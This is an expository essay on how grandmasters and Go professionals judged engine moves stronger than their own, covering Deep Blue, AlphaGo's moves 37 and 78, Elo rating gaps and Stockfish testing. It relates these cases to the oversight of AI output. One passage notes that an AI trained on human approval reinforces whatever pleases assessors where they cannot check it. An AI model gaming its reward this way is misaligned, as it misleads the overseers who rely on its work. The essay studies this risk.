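# How chess and Go engines judge moves that human experts cannot, and whether the method carries over to open-ended tasks

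## Background: engines, ratings and the problem of judging a stronger player

A chess or Go engine is a computer program that plays the game and can estimate how good a position or move is. The best engines have long been stronger than any person. For chess, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the crossover to 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 was rated 2902 on a Swedish list of computer ratings and the top human, Garry Kasparov, was rated 2851. In Go, the crossover came a decade later, when AlphaGo, a program from Google's research company DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Grandmasters and Go professionals now judge the programs' moves, and their own, by checking them with other programs.

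Developers train and check many AI systems by asking people whether the output is good, which works only while people can tell. Chess and Go engines surpassed human experts some time ago, so there is a record of the methods the experts then adopted and how well they worked. Whether the same methods could be used to judge a plan, a report or a piece of research depends on which features of the games they relied on.

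### The rules, and the true value of a position

Each side in chess starts with sixteen pieces on a board of 64 squares, and the players move in turn. A player wins by checkmate, which means attacking the enemy king so that it cannot escape capture. Taking other pieces usually helps a great deal, but only as a means to checkmate. Many games are draws, for instance because the same position has come up three times, or because each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.

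In Go, the players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones stay in place unless the opponent completely surrounds and removes them. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Black moves first, so White receives a fixed number of points in compensation, usually 6½ or 7½. The half point prevents ties.

Chess and Go involve no dice or hidden cards, and every game ends. Each position therefore has a result that perfect play by both sides would produce: a win for one side or, in chess, possibly a draw. Game theorists call this the game-theoretic value. In principle, one can find it by backward induction, which starts from finished positions, where the rules determine the result. One move earlier, the position is won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a win for that player, lost if every move leads to a win for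 the opponent, and otherwise drawn. Repeating this step eventually gives the value of the starting position. *Chess AI* (Maharaj, Polson and Turk, 2021) describes this procedure and opens with a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann: "in theory, there must be a solution, a right procedure in any position".

On this account, a mistake is a move that turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss, so whether a move is a mistake does not depend on anyone's taste. But the calculation needed to identify mistakes this way is usually far too long to carry out. Computers have completed it for chess positions with seven or fewer pieces. The value of the starting position in either game is unknown, as is the value of nearly every position that a professional has to think hard about.

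### Evaluation and search

An engine estimates a position's true value using an evaluation and a search. The evaluation assigns a number to a single position without looking ahead. The search explores possible moves and replies, and applies the evaluation to the positions where it stops.

Klein (2022), in *Neural Networks for Chess*, uses a standard attacking pattern to show why an engine needs both search and evaluation. Material is equal and White has perhaps a little more space, so an evaluation of the position as it stands gives White a small advantage. But White can give up a bishop for a pawn beside the black king and then check with a knight, and a few moves later every line ends in checkmate or a large gain of material. Those later positions are easy to judge, and the engine uses their evaluations to update that of the first position, which it now rates as much better for White.

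An engine works backwards from the scores of the positions it reaches, assuming that each side picks what is best for itself. Suppose that White has two candidate moves and that positive numbers favour White. After move A, Black can choose between positions scored at +0.5 and +1; after move B, between −1 and +3. Black will take the lower number each time, so A is worth +0.5 and B is worth −1. White should play A, even though the highest-scoring position comes after B. Once the search has found that A secures +0.5 and that one reply to B leads to −1, it can skip Black's other replies to B, because none of them can raise B's value above −1. This is the main shortcut in the search, and it is called alpha-beta pruning.

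Stockfish, a free chess engine developed by volunteers, relies on this method. It evaluates positions quickly and examines an enormous number of them. Maharaj and colleagues explain in their account of version 14 that the search is also selective. It abandons some lines early because they look much worse than an alternative it has already found, and it searches moves late in its ordering less deeply. A reported depth of 30 half-moves therefore does not mean the engine has examined every line of that length.

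Up to version 11, Stockfish evaluated positions with rules that programmers had written by hand. These were hard to write, partly because strong players often cannot state them. Klein reports that Stefan Meyer-Kahlen, who wrote the engine Shredder, asked a strong player what was wrong with a bad move by his program, hoping for an answer he could code. The player said only that one doesn't play like that. Version 12 of Stockfish added a small neural network, a program that learns from examples, with just four layers so that it runs quickly on an ordinary processor. Its developers trained it to predict the number that the handwritten evaluation would reach after a search of moderate depth, so one quick evaluation approximates the result of a short search.

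AlphaGo and its successors divide the labour differently. The successors include DeepMind's AlphaZero, which plays chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi; Leela Chess Zero, a public project to reproduce AlphaZero for chess; and KataGo, an open-source Go engine. All of them lean on much larger networks. A policy network gives each legal move a probability of being the right one, and a value network estimates the result of the game from the current position. (In the later engines these are two outputs of a single network.) The search then visits far fewer positions than Stockfish does, and it starts with the ones that the networks recommend. At each step down the tree, AlphaZero follows the move with the highest value of

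Q + C × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average estimate from earlier visits to that move, P the policy network's probability for it, N the number of visits so far to all the moves in the position and n the number of visits to this one; C controls how widely the search explores. A move with a high P gets visits early. As n grows the second term shrinks, and what the search has found counts for more than the first impression. At the end the engine plays the move with the most visits.

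AlphaZero learned through self-play, from millions of games against itself. Training adjusted the value network towards the actual results and the policy network towards the moves the search had visited most. A better policy improves the search, which in turn gives the policy a better target. AlphaZero used no human games, unlike the original AlphaGo, which began with games by strong human players. The rules determine the result of each game, so training relies on an outcome that does not depend on anyone's opinion of the moves.

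Maharaj and colleagues tested the chess engines Leela and Stockfish on a famously hard endgame puzzle. Once the researchers had supplied the first move of the solution, Leela found the forced checkmate after searching 5.5 million positions, whereas Stockfish needed about 500 million. Without that help, Leela missed the solution even after searching 60 million positions, while Stockfish found it.

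The two designs have since grown closer. Stockfish's developers wrote in their September 2026 announcement of Stockfish 19 that they had used a strong Leela network to rescore all of its hundreds of billions of training positions. The two engines' evaluations of a move are therefore not wholly independent.

### How ratings measure the gap

The usual measure of playing strength is the Elo rating. The physicist Arpad Elo devised the system in 1959 and the international chess federation, FIDE, adopted it in 1970; Go players use it too, as *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems* (2024) recounts. Each player has a number, which rises after results better than the system predicted and falls after worse ones. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. For a player whose rating is d points below the opponent's, the prediction is

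expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

Equally rated players can each expect to score half a point per game. A player rated 200 points below the opponent can expect 0.24, and one rated 400 points below can expect 0.09.

The highest human chess rating is 2882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in May 2014, according to Guinness World Records. He still led the human list in March 2026, with 2840, according to *Van Foreest Enters Top-20 In March Rating List* (2026). The forum post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* puts an engine at 3700, 818 points above Carlsen's record. At that gap, the human's expected score per game is 1/(1 + 10^(818/400)), or about 1/112 (0.9 per cent). The human would score about one point in 112 games, almost certainly from two draws, according to the post.

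The calculation is less exact than it looks, because 2882 and 3700 belong to different scales, and hardly any games between engines and people connect the two. Ratings also differ from one engine list to another. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, a bulletin from a group of volunteer testers, rated Stockfish 18 at 4093 on one list and 3829 on another, both for chess with shuffled starting positions. On the first list a rival engine, Reckless, was eight points higher, which is within the margin of error. Computer Chess Index (2026) rated the same version of Stockfish at 3553, 3627 or 3665, depending on the time control. The formula gives Carlsen an expected score of 2 per cent if Stockfish is rated 3553, and a tenth of one per cent if it is rated 4093. Version 19 is up to 44 points stronger than version 18 by its developers' own tests, but Banks's group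 was only beginning to test it.

In *Real engine ELO*, a thread on a computer-chess forum, De Billoëz (2026) took a gap of about 200 points between a fast rating list and a slower one as a sign that at least one of them was wrong. John Kominek, another member, replied that the lists cover unconnected pools of players and that each can be accurate for its own pool. The keepers of the Swedish list did try to match human ratings, and lowered the whole list several times, including by 100 points in 2000. The year 2006 is therefore a rough date for the crossing.

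A rating also depends on the choice of opponents. The Elo formula assumes that if A tends to beat B, and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves that without this assumption, the estimated ratings vary with who plays whom. Kominek found a practical case of misleading pairings in tests with very large searches. When each version of Stockfish played only copies of itself with more or less search, version 10 earned a higher rating than version 11. When he matched the two directly, with equal search, version 11 won 123 games, lost 50 and drew 475. Still, no plausible correction for the choice of opponents would close the rating gap between the best engines and the best people.

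### Judging a stronger player

When a grandmaster dislikes an engine's move, either the move is a mistake or the grandmaster has missed its point, and the grandmaster can't tell which. Knowing more about the game would help only by making the grandmaster a stronger player. Anyone who could identify the best move in every position could also play it, and so would be at least as strong as the engine.

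Judging is sometimes easier than playing. Once someone has pointed out the bishop sacrifice in Klein's example, an amateur can follow the moves to checkmate and confirm that it works. But many strong moves can't be confirmed this way. Their benefit may be a slightly better position thirty moves later, and that position also has to be judged.

Kasparov made both possible errors in his 1997 match loss to IBM's computer Deep Blue: he suspected cheating behind a sound move and mistook a faulty one for deep calculation. In the second game, according to Klein, the machine passed up the win of a pawn to place its pieces better. Kasparov did not believe a computer could do this and hinted that a human had intervened. He later wrote that he had been wrong and owed the Deep Blue team an apology; even engines on sale in 1997 could find the move. In the first game, Deep Blue had made a strange rook move.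 According to Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of its developers, Kasparov's team analyzed the move at length and concluded that the machine must have seen a checkmate twenty or more moves away, but the move came from a bug. AI Impacts points out that Deep Blue was not necessarily the better player overall. In 2016, AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol put Go professionals in a similar position.

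Asking a stronger engine avoids this difficulty but introduces another, because the engine's evaluation is only a proxy for winning. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control, and Goodhart's law has since become a general warning about proxies. It applies to engines because a search looks through millions of positions for the highest evaluations, and positions that the evaluation overrates are likely to be among them. Klein describes a 2008 game in which Rybka had more material than Hikaru Nakamura, but the position was blocked and the extra material was useless. The engine avoided a draw by repetition, eventually made a bad move, and lost a game of more than 174 moves. Human approval is a similar proxy for good work. Training that rewards an AI system for approval will improve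 the work where the assessors can tell good from bad, but elsewhere it will reinforce whatever pleases them.

Players guard against these errors with a series of checks, in roughly this order. They form a first opinion of the move, choose an engine whose results give them some reason to trust it, and work out what its number means. A deeper search may overturn that number, as may a second engine of a different design or a comparison with positions whose true value has been settled by complete calculation. Players can also test the engine more aggressively by looking for mistakes that would let them beat it. Where no stronger engine exists, players and developers have less to check its verdicts against. Even after all these checks, a person may not have learned anything from the verdict. The checks need to be understood before asking which of them would still be available for work that has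 no fixed rules and no final score.

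## First opinions: how experts judged machine moves, and how those judgements held up

The match between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol is a good record of how experts judged a machine's moves before they could check them with a stronger engine. Lee, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles, played five games against the program in Seoul between 9 and 15 March 2016 and lost four. Professionals commented live, and DeepMind later released some of the win rates (estimates of its own chance of winning) that AlphaGo had computed during play. Later engines have analysed the same positions. AlphaGo's 2016 evaluations are also open to correction, because its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, won all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee, according to *AlphaGo*, an archive of the program's games.

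AlphaGo's developers were no better placed to judge its moves. NPR's *After Three Losses Master Go Player Scores a Win Against Computer* (2016) reports that the programmers did not consider themselves good enough at Go to test its weaknesses. David Silver, who led the project, followed the games from a control room where he could see AlphaGo's predictions and hear the broadcasts. The commentators disagreed, and he said in *The mystery behind AlphaGo's Move 37* (2016) that he found it "hard to know what to believe".

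### Game 2, move 37

AlphaGo played Black in the second game. Its 37th move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing stone, on the side nearer the centre, to press that stone towards the edge of the board. Players normally do this to stones on the third line from the edge, but Lee's stone was on the fourth, which put AlphaGo's on the fifth. Pressing on a stone that high lets the opponent take territory along the fourth line, and most professionals thought this was too much to give away.

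One of the two English-language commentators called move 37 very strange, and the other said he had thought it was a mistake. Michael Redmond, one of the two and a professional of the top rank, nine dan, described it as creative and unique. Lee left the room for a while and took nearly fifteen minutes to reply. In emeraldemon's forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a member reported second-hand the same day that Gu Li, a leading Chinese professional, and some colleagues had laughed at one of AlphaGo's moves and rated it well below top level, but the member wasn't sure it was move 37. Another member thought that Takemiya, a nine-dan professional who had pressed opponents with moves even farther from the edge of the board, would have approved.

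Fan Hui was the quickest to change his mind about the move. Fan, the European champion, had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo in October 2015 and had spent the following months playing against it as an adviser to the team. He too found the move odd at first, but after about ten seconds he saw how it worked with the 18 black stones already on the board. He called it beautiful, though not a move a human would play.

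After the game, Silver looked up AlphaGo's calculations and found that it had put the probability of a human playing the move at one in 10,000. AlphaGo had learned to estimate this probability from human games, and it is the P in the search formula given earlier. The shoulder hit therefore started with a thousandth of the weight of a move at one in ten. This low weight steered the search away from the move, so it must have scored well when the search did examine it, or AlphaGo would not have played it.

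DevPulse's *Move 37* misreports the one-in-10,000 figure as AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning with the move. An engine that gave the move so low a chance of winning would have played a different one. American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016) reports that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said the program was confident of victory from about the middle of the game. The professional commentators could not tell at that point who was ahead.

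More than three years later, KataGo's analysis largely supported AlphaGo's move. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo would first make one exchange elsewhere (a move and its expected reply) and then play the same shoulder hit. If KataGo is right, the commentator who thought the move was a mistake was wrong, and so were any professionals who laughed at it.

### Game 4, move 78

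Lee, playing White, was losing the fourth game. AlphaGo was stronger in the centre, and Lee had to gain something there to stay in the game. At move 78 he played a wedge at L11, placing a stone directly between two black ones. AlphaGo answered at K10, Lee's stones in the centre broke out, and AlphaGo resigned after move 180.

Redmond called move 78 "really brilliant" that day and said it had enabled Lee to win, according to American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016). Gu Li reportedly called it divine. Google later put the probability of a human playing it at one in 10,000, the same as for move 37.

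Not every professional agreed, even during the game. apetresc (2016), in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, asked whether the move would have worked if Black had replied at L10, the point directly below Lee's stone. Other forum members replied that Kim Myungwan, a nine-dan commentating on another broadcast, had tried this reply and found nothing good for White. Zhang Dongyue, a Chinese professional, searched for an answer to L10 after the game without finding one. The next day, Redmond told Garlock (2016), in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*, that he was now convinced the move didn't work. The refutation was not obvious, though. An Younggil, an eight-dan who later posted his own version of it, had not seen L10 while watching. In one analysis quoted on the forum, White also gained enough elsewhere after L10 to keep the game close.

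Lee himself claimed the least for the move. According to a forum member's translation of his press conference remarks, he said he had looked for alternatives and found none, and that the praise puzzled him.

AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning did not reflect its mistake for eight moves. According to NPR, Hassabis wrote on Twitter that the program went wrong at move 79, its reply to the wedge, but that the output of its value network was about 70 per cent then and "dived" only at move 87. A mistake that shows up so late is usually a sign that the search did not look far enough ahead, or did not look at the right moves.

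Later engine analysis supports the doubters. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), KataGo still has Black comfortably ahead after move 78. *Revisiting Lee Sedol’s match 4 “God move” with Leela Zero* (2018) describes an amateur's earlier test of the position on Leela Zero, an open-source Go engine. Starting from the position before Lee's move, Leela Zero ran about five million playouts (simulated continuations). It put Black's win rate above 80 per cent and never considered the wedge. When the amateur played the wedge, Leela Zero chose the same replies as AlphaGo up to move 83, where it preferred a different move. He then let it play both sides from there, with two million playouts per move, until White's win rate fell below 10 per cent and White resigned.

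This was a single game, played by a small version of the network. Leela Zero concluded that the wedge fails, but it missed L10, the move that best shows why. Still, if Leela Zero's play from move 83 is sound, Black had a winning position four moves after AlphaGo's supposed blunder at K10, so that move did not lose the game by itself.

Much of the disagreement about move 78 comes from two meanings of "good". If White was already lost, as the engines' evaluations indicated and most of the professionals believed, no move could have changed that, so the wedge was neither a winning move nor, strictly, a mistake. It could still have been the best practical choice, because it made a wrong reply likely. Solomon, another member of the forum, first suggested that the move was a kind of trick, but later decided that it was White's best try, even though L10 was a better answer than K10. Redmond's first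 opinion was right about the move's effect on AlphaGo but probably wrong about the position.

Redmond and Kim found this out without a stronger engine, once they had time and a specific reply to test. One strong amateur on the forum thought that a player of his own class could have found L10 with some thought. Move 78 was easier to check than move 37 because it came down to a local fight, in which a player can follow the main lines to the end. Move 37, the shoulder hit, affected the whole board and had no such line to follow.

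Anders Kierulf, who writes Go software, lists AlphaGo's moves 87 and 161 among its bad ones in *Wishful Thinking*, because they were threats that the opponent could easily answer and they lost points or future chances. But the commentators had been wrong about strange moves earlier in the week. According to *Alphago deepmind go match 4 result*, they now wondered whether AlphaGo's play after move 87 was mistaken or an unusual strategy that would pay off later. It was mistaken, but the experts had learned from the earlier games not to trust their own disapproval, and this made them slower to recognise real errors.

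### Game 5, moves 58 and 59

In September 2016 DeepMind published commentaries on all five games, written by Fan Hui with analysis by Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang, both nine-dan players. The commentaries include assessments the program made during the games, as Garlock (2016) notes in *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”*. *Game 5* (Fan, Gu and Zhou, 2016), on the last game, shows how an apparent blunder looked to both sides.

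AlphaGo had White, and its win rate at move 26 was 56 per cent. A complicated fight followed, and by move 57 many live commentators had found a continuation that would put Black in serious trouble. AlphaGo played a different move at 58, and after Lee's reply at 59, White could no longer save its group from capture. Fan wondered whether AlphaGo had blundered again, as it had in game 4, but when he checked the data, the win rate had hardly changed.

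He explains that the dead stones were still useful. Earlier in the game, Black could have refuted White's next move, 60. That refutation no longer worked, because White could respond by reviving the dead stones when Black was short of room and capturing Black's stones outside. White therefore gained a lot at the bottom of the board, and by move 68 the win rate was above 70 per cent.

Fan wrote that move 58 was foolish for a player who looks for the best move, as humans do, and that AlphaGo may have missed a chance to decide the game there. His only claim in the move's favour was that White was not behind afterwards. Redmond pointed to an earlier move. After the game, he said that move 48 looked like a mistake, similar to the one in game 4 (quoted by Hassabis, 2016, in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*).

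A steady win rate is weak evidence that a suspicious move was sound when the estimate comes from the engine that played it. AlphaGo's estimate had also stayed steady after its mistake at move 79 in game 4. At move 59 in game 5, nobody could have used that number alone to distinguish the two cases. The estimate for game 5 later rose instead of collapsing, reaching 84 per cent at move 90 and 92 per cent at move 144. Lee resigned at move 280.

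Lee contributed to that rise. At move 79 he made his group safe instead of pushing out into the centre, and Fan suspected that Lee regretted this move more than any other in the match. Fan thought Lee would have pushed out nine times in ten, and blamed the choice mainly on overconfidence, because Lee had just captured a group unexpectedly and believed he was ahead. If Fan was right, AlphaGo's odd exchange helped it win partly because Lee misjudged what he had gained from it. An engine that assumes strong replies would not have factored in that misjudgement.

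### Chess: Kasparov's suspicion and Caruana's missed win

Kasparov's two misjudgements of Deep Blue's moves in 1997, described earlier, resemble those in Seoul. He suspected human intervention behind one sound move, the machine's 36th in the second game. *Some questions after move 37* (2016), a blog post from the week of the Seoul match, compares that move with AlphaGo's and calls a similar accusation against AlphaGo absurd, because no human observer understood move 37 well enough to have suggested it.

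Kasparov also misjudged the end of the second game with Deep Blue. He resigned after the machine's 45th move because he thought he was lost, but analysts soon found that he could probably have drawn by perpetual check, which means checking the king repeatedly so that the opponent never has time to use an advantage. Deep Blue's last moves had allowed this chance, so they were worse than he believed. A few moves before he overrated the machine by resigning, he had underrated it by thinking that a sound move was beyond it.

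By 2018 every spectator could follow a game with an engine that was stronger than the players. In the sixth game of that year's world championship match in London, Magnus Carlsen and his challenger Fabiano Caruana drew after 80 moves. During the game, Sesse, a powerful computer in Norway running Stockfish, showed a forced win for Caruana that started with a quiet bishop move at move 68. A few moves later, Caruana would have had to put his knight on a square where it appeared to be trapped. Kasparov commented that if Caruana had played this, people would have called for metal detectors.

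Caruana never considered the winning idea, and no one could have expected a human player to. An expert's first opinion can only cover moves the expert has thought of, and when a draw looks natural, the expert has no reason to suspect a missed move. Engines can also miss moves this way. Leela Zero ran five million playouts without trying Lee's wedge.

The table sets out the seven judgements.

| Episode | First opinion | The playing engine | Later analysis |
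|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, game 1: odd rook move | Kasparov's team saw very deep calculation | Played it because of a bug | Too generous to the machine |
| Deep Blue, game 2: move 36 | Kasparov suspected human help | Preferred it to winning a pawn | A sound move that 1997 engines could find |
| Deep Blue, game 2: final position | Kasparov thought it lost and resigned | Had allowed a perpetual check | Probably a draw |
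| AlphaGo, game 2: move 37 | "Very strange"; a mistake; beautiful | One in 10,000 that a human would play it | KataGo plays it after one exchange |
| Lee, game 4: move 78 | Brilliant, with some dissent | About 70 per cent for AlphaGo until move 87 | KataGo keeps a comfortable lead for Black |
| AlphaGo, game 5: moves 58–59 | Apparent blunder | Win rate almost unchanged | Fan: a missed chance, but White not behind |
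| Carlsen–Caruana, game 6: move 68 | Neither player saw a win | No engine was playing | Stockfish reports a forced win for Black |

Experts condemned sound moves and admired faulty ones, so no simple correction would have fixed their opinions. A commentator who decided after move 37 to trust whatever AlphaGo played would have been wrong about move 79 three days later. These cases show that a strong first reaction, whether dislike or admiration, is poor evidence about a move whose purpose the expert can't work out. They don't show how often experts go wrong, because people remember such cases for being surprising.

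### Why winning the game does not prove that a move was good

Many accounts of move 37 treat AlphaGo's win as proof that the move was good. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, writes that commentators first thought the move was a mistake but that it "proved to be decisive", because about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. This is better than citing the win alone, because it explains what the stone did. But a professional game leaves more than a hundred stones on the board, and many of them help the winner. To call move 37 decisive, we would need to know what would have happened if AlphaGo had played elsewhere, and the game itself cannot show this.

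The second game went on for 174 moves after the shoulder hit, and in two accounts from the time, the win depended on much of that later play. The Korean commentator Yoo Changhyuk, a nine-dan, blamed mistakes Lee made late in the game with little time left, in remarks that Hassabis published that day. An Younggil called Lee's reply to move 37 exquisite and thought the lead changed hands several times before the endgame.

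A strong player will also win many games in spite of a poor move. Suppose, for illustration, that AlphaGo would have won 80 per cent of games from this position if the shoulder hit was a good move and 70 per cent if it was a bad one. Someone who had no idea which was true, and gave each possibility a probability of one half, would then learn that AlphaGo had won. The probability that the move was good becomes

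0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7) ≈ 0.53

so one win moves the observer from 50 to 53 per cent. To distinguish the two rates with the usual statistical confidence, one would have to play the position out about 300 times with the shoulder hit and about 300 times with the alternative. People who say that the result vindicated the move are relying on one game.

The result of a game does not show whether a particular move in it was good or bad. Lee won Game 4 with a wedge that probably would have failed against the best reply, so Redmond was probably right to have second thoughts about it. The result can also depend on a human's judgement of the position. Deep Blue won its second game against Kasparov only because he resigned a position he could probably have drawn. All five games in Seoul also ended in resignation, but there the losing side seems to have judged the position correctly.

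A game's result can show that a move was good when the line from the move to the end is short and forced, as with the bishop sacrifice in Klein's example. Moves like the shoulder hit have no such line, so they have to be compared with their alternatives from the same position. KataGo's analysis of game 2 makes this comparison, and it is better evidence for move 37 than Lee's resignation, as long as KataGo evaluates the positions that follow accurately.

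## Choosing a judge: how match results led professionals to rely on engines

A professional cannot directly confirm that KataGo judged move 37 correctly, but can see who wins when engines play people or each other. These results persuaded chess and Go professionals to rely on engines. Go players had little more than a year to get used to losing, compared with about ten years for chess players.

### Chess: from Deep Blue to opening preparation

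Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3½–2½ in 1997, but the match did not settle who was stronger, and IBM never gave him a rematch. Professionals already used commercial programs to look for tactical mistakes, but trusted them much less to evaluate quiet positions.

Kasparov next proposed letting players consult engines during the game. In León in 1998, he and Veselin Topalov each played with a computer at hand. The match ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month before. In 2005 an online tournament admitted any combination of people and programs. Several grandmasters entered, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won. They ran several engines on three computers and were good at deciding which engine to trust.

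Serious matches on even terms ended at about the same time. Vladimir Kramnik drew 4–4 with the engine Deep Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov drew 3–3 with Deep Junior in 2003. In 2005 Michael Adams, one of the world's ten best players, lost five of six games to the machine Hydra and drew the other. The next year Kramnik, by then the undisputed world champion, lost 4–2 to Deep Fritz running on hardware that anyone could buy. No reigning champion has played such a match since.

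Later human opponents needed a handicap to compete with engines. In January 2016 the engine Komodo gave Hikaru Nakamura a different advantage in each of four games, such as an extra pawn. He drew three and lost the last. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon beat Komodo 5–1 with an extra knight. But versions of Leela trained to set problems for weaker opponents have since beaten grandmasters in fast games despite starting a knight down. The handicap an engine can give therefore depends on its training as well as its strength in even games.

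By then grandmasters routinely prepared their openings with engines. According to Jacobs, in *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules*, they often play the first 10 to 20 moves from memory, following lines that both sides have checked and know to be even. All twelve slow games of the 2018 title match were drawn. Some younger players now choose lines that the engine rates slightly lower, because the opponent is less likely to have studied them. At the 2024 Candidates Tournament, Praggnanandhaa Rameshbabu won a game with an opening move that engines had long rated as inferior and that the commentator Peter Leko had not seen in 25 years. These players don't dispute the engine's rating, but they accept a move that is slightly worse against perfect play because a human opponent will probably not play perfectly.

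Spectators also see the engine's judgments. Most broadcasts of top events show an evaluation bar, a strip beside the board that fills with white or black as the engine's evaluation changes.

DeepMind (2018) then reported that AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish, the leading engine, in a 1,000-game match, with 155 wins, six losses and the rest draws. AlphaZero often gave up material for long-lasting pressure, and it often pushed the pawn at the edge of the board towards the enemy king. The English player Natasha Regan, who studied the games for a book, told DeepMind that AlphaZero's analysis differed from that of both top engines and top grandmasters. Carlsen said in 2019 that AlphaZero had influenced his own play. Players who had treated Stockfish's low evaluation of a sacrifice as final now had a reason to re-examine the move.

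In correspondence chess, players have days for each move, and the international federation allows them to use engines. Nearly all games between the top players end in draws, because players with days to check a move rarely make a losing mistake. This supports the common belief that chess is a draw with perfect play. It also makes it hard to tell from results at this level who is better, and people who test engines have the same problem.

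### Go: from AlphaGo to an engine on every player's computer

Before AlphaGo, Go professionals had no engine worth consulting. According to SMARTmania's *Před ChatGPT byl AlphaGo*, earlier programs had beaten top professionals only with a handicap of four extra stones at the start. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had developed the search method behind those programs, guessed that winning without a handicap might take another ten years.

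Lee Sedol's defeat in March 2016 left room for doubt, because he had won a game. On 29 December, an unknown account called Magister, later renamed Master, began playing professionals on the Go server Tygem, about ten games a day, and then moved to another server. According to Wikipedia, DeepMind confirmed on 4 January 2017 that the player was an updated AlphaGo. Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, had been told in advance. Gu Li had offered 100,000 yuan to the first person to beat it, but it finished with a record of 60–0, according to Fortune (2017).

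Sixty straight wins are much stronger evidence than a 4–1 match. If the professionals had had a 5 per cent chance in each game, the probability of AlphaGo winning all 60 would have been 0.95⁶⁰, or about 0.046. Their chance was therefore probably below 5 per cent, which would put AlphaGo more than 500 Elo points ahead. The games were fast, however, which favours a computer. In May 2017 Ke played three slow games against AlphaGo and lost them all.

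DeepMind retired the program after that match but promised to share what it had learned. In December 2017, it did so by releasing an online teaching tool. SiliconANGLE's *Learn Go tips from Google DeepMind’s champion AI, AlphaGo* (2017) describes the tool as a collection of about 6,000 popular opening sequences, drawn from 231,000 human games and 75 that AlphaGo had played against people, with AlphaGo's win rate for each move. DeepMind, quoted in *AlphaGo Teach discussion (Go Tool from DeepMind)*, explained that each win rate came from a separate search of 10 million simulations. Fan Hui, quoted by Yicai Global, said the tool contained more than 370,000 moves.

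Professionals took these numbers seriously at once. Before the end of the month, Ke complained that an opponent had memorised the tool's variations, which took away the advantage he used to gain in the opening. But the tool was a fixed list, so players could not use it to find out why a natural reply was missing or how AlphaGo would evaluate a position from a game they had just played.

Open-source engines removed that limit. Volunteers began training Leela Zero on their own computers in late 2017, using the published method of AlphaGo Zero. Facebook released ELF OpenGo in 2018, after the engine had won all 20 of its test games against top professionals. The American programmer David Wu released KataGo in 2019. A player could now enter any position, try a different move and see the reply the engine predicted. In a discussion on Karlsson's website, one contributor cites three researchers who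 thought Leela Zero had helped players more than AlphaGo because it showed the reasoning behind its moves. "Reasoning" here means the continuations the engine examined, since it gives no explanation in words.

KataGo became the usual choice for reasons besides its strength, since FineArt, an engine from the Chinese company Tencent, is also far stronger than any professional. The American Go teacher Nate Morse told the game designer Frank Lantz in an interview that he thinks players took to KataGo because it is free to download and estimates the score in points. Professionals already judge a game by counting points, so they could compare KataGo's estimate with their own. Its users then donated computer time to its training, which made it stronger.

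Korean professionals briefly disagreed about using AI at all, but the opposition faded once DeepMind had published its research, according to Segye Ilbo's *프로기사 연구 모임 시들… ‘AI 스승’에 대국 공부*, published for the tenth anniversary of the Seoul match. An official of the Korean association recalled that the best way to study used to be playing a professional and then reviewing the game together. Now many professionals review their games with KataGo, and a long-established study group has lost its purpose.

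By 2026, it was normal for professionals to use engines every day. The MIT Technology Review article *AI Is Rewiring How the World's Best Go Players Think*, from February, describes professionals who train to reproduce the engine's moves even when they can't see the reason for them. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that the moves of Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, match the engine's choice a little over 37 per cent of the time. At an anniversary event in April, Shin said that everyone now studies with AI and that he had tried to become more like it, but that players should not give up their own style to do so, Asia Today reported.

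### How testers rank engines against each other

Once every engine beats every professional, games against people can't show which engine is best, so developers play the engines against each other. Because the differences are small, this takes many games. Stockfish's developers test each proposed change by playing the new version against the old one on a network of computers lent by volunteers.

Suppose a change is worth 5 Elo points. The Elo formula then gives the new version an expected score of 0.5072 per game, an edge of 0.0072 over an equal opponent. If 60 per cent of games are drawn and the rest divide almost evenly, the standard deviation is about 0.316 for a single game's result and 0.316/√n for the average score over n games. After 100 games this is 0.032, more than four times the edge, so 100 games are far too few to reliably detect the improvement.

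To limit the risk of accepting a worthless change to 5 per cent, and the risk of rejecting a real 5-point gain to 5 per cent as well, the edge has to be 2 × 1.645 times that chance variation. The number of games needed is

n = (2 × 1.645 × 0.316 / 0.0072)² ≈ 21,000

Stockfish's testers shorten this with a sequential test, which checks the results as they come in and stops when there is enough evidence. It weights each result by how much more likely that result would be if the change added 5 points than if it added none. With the same share of draws, a win adds about 0.035 to the total, a loss subtracts about 0.037 and a draw doesn't change it. The testers accept the change if the total reaches 2.94, the natural logarithm of 19 (odds of 95 to 5), and reject it at −2.94. A true 5-point gain passes after about 10,000 games on average, half as many as in the fixed test. A change that weakens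 the engine by 10 points usually fails after two or three thousand. In practice the developers look for gains even smaller than 5 points, and some of their tests need more than 100,000 games.

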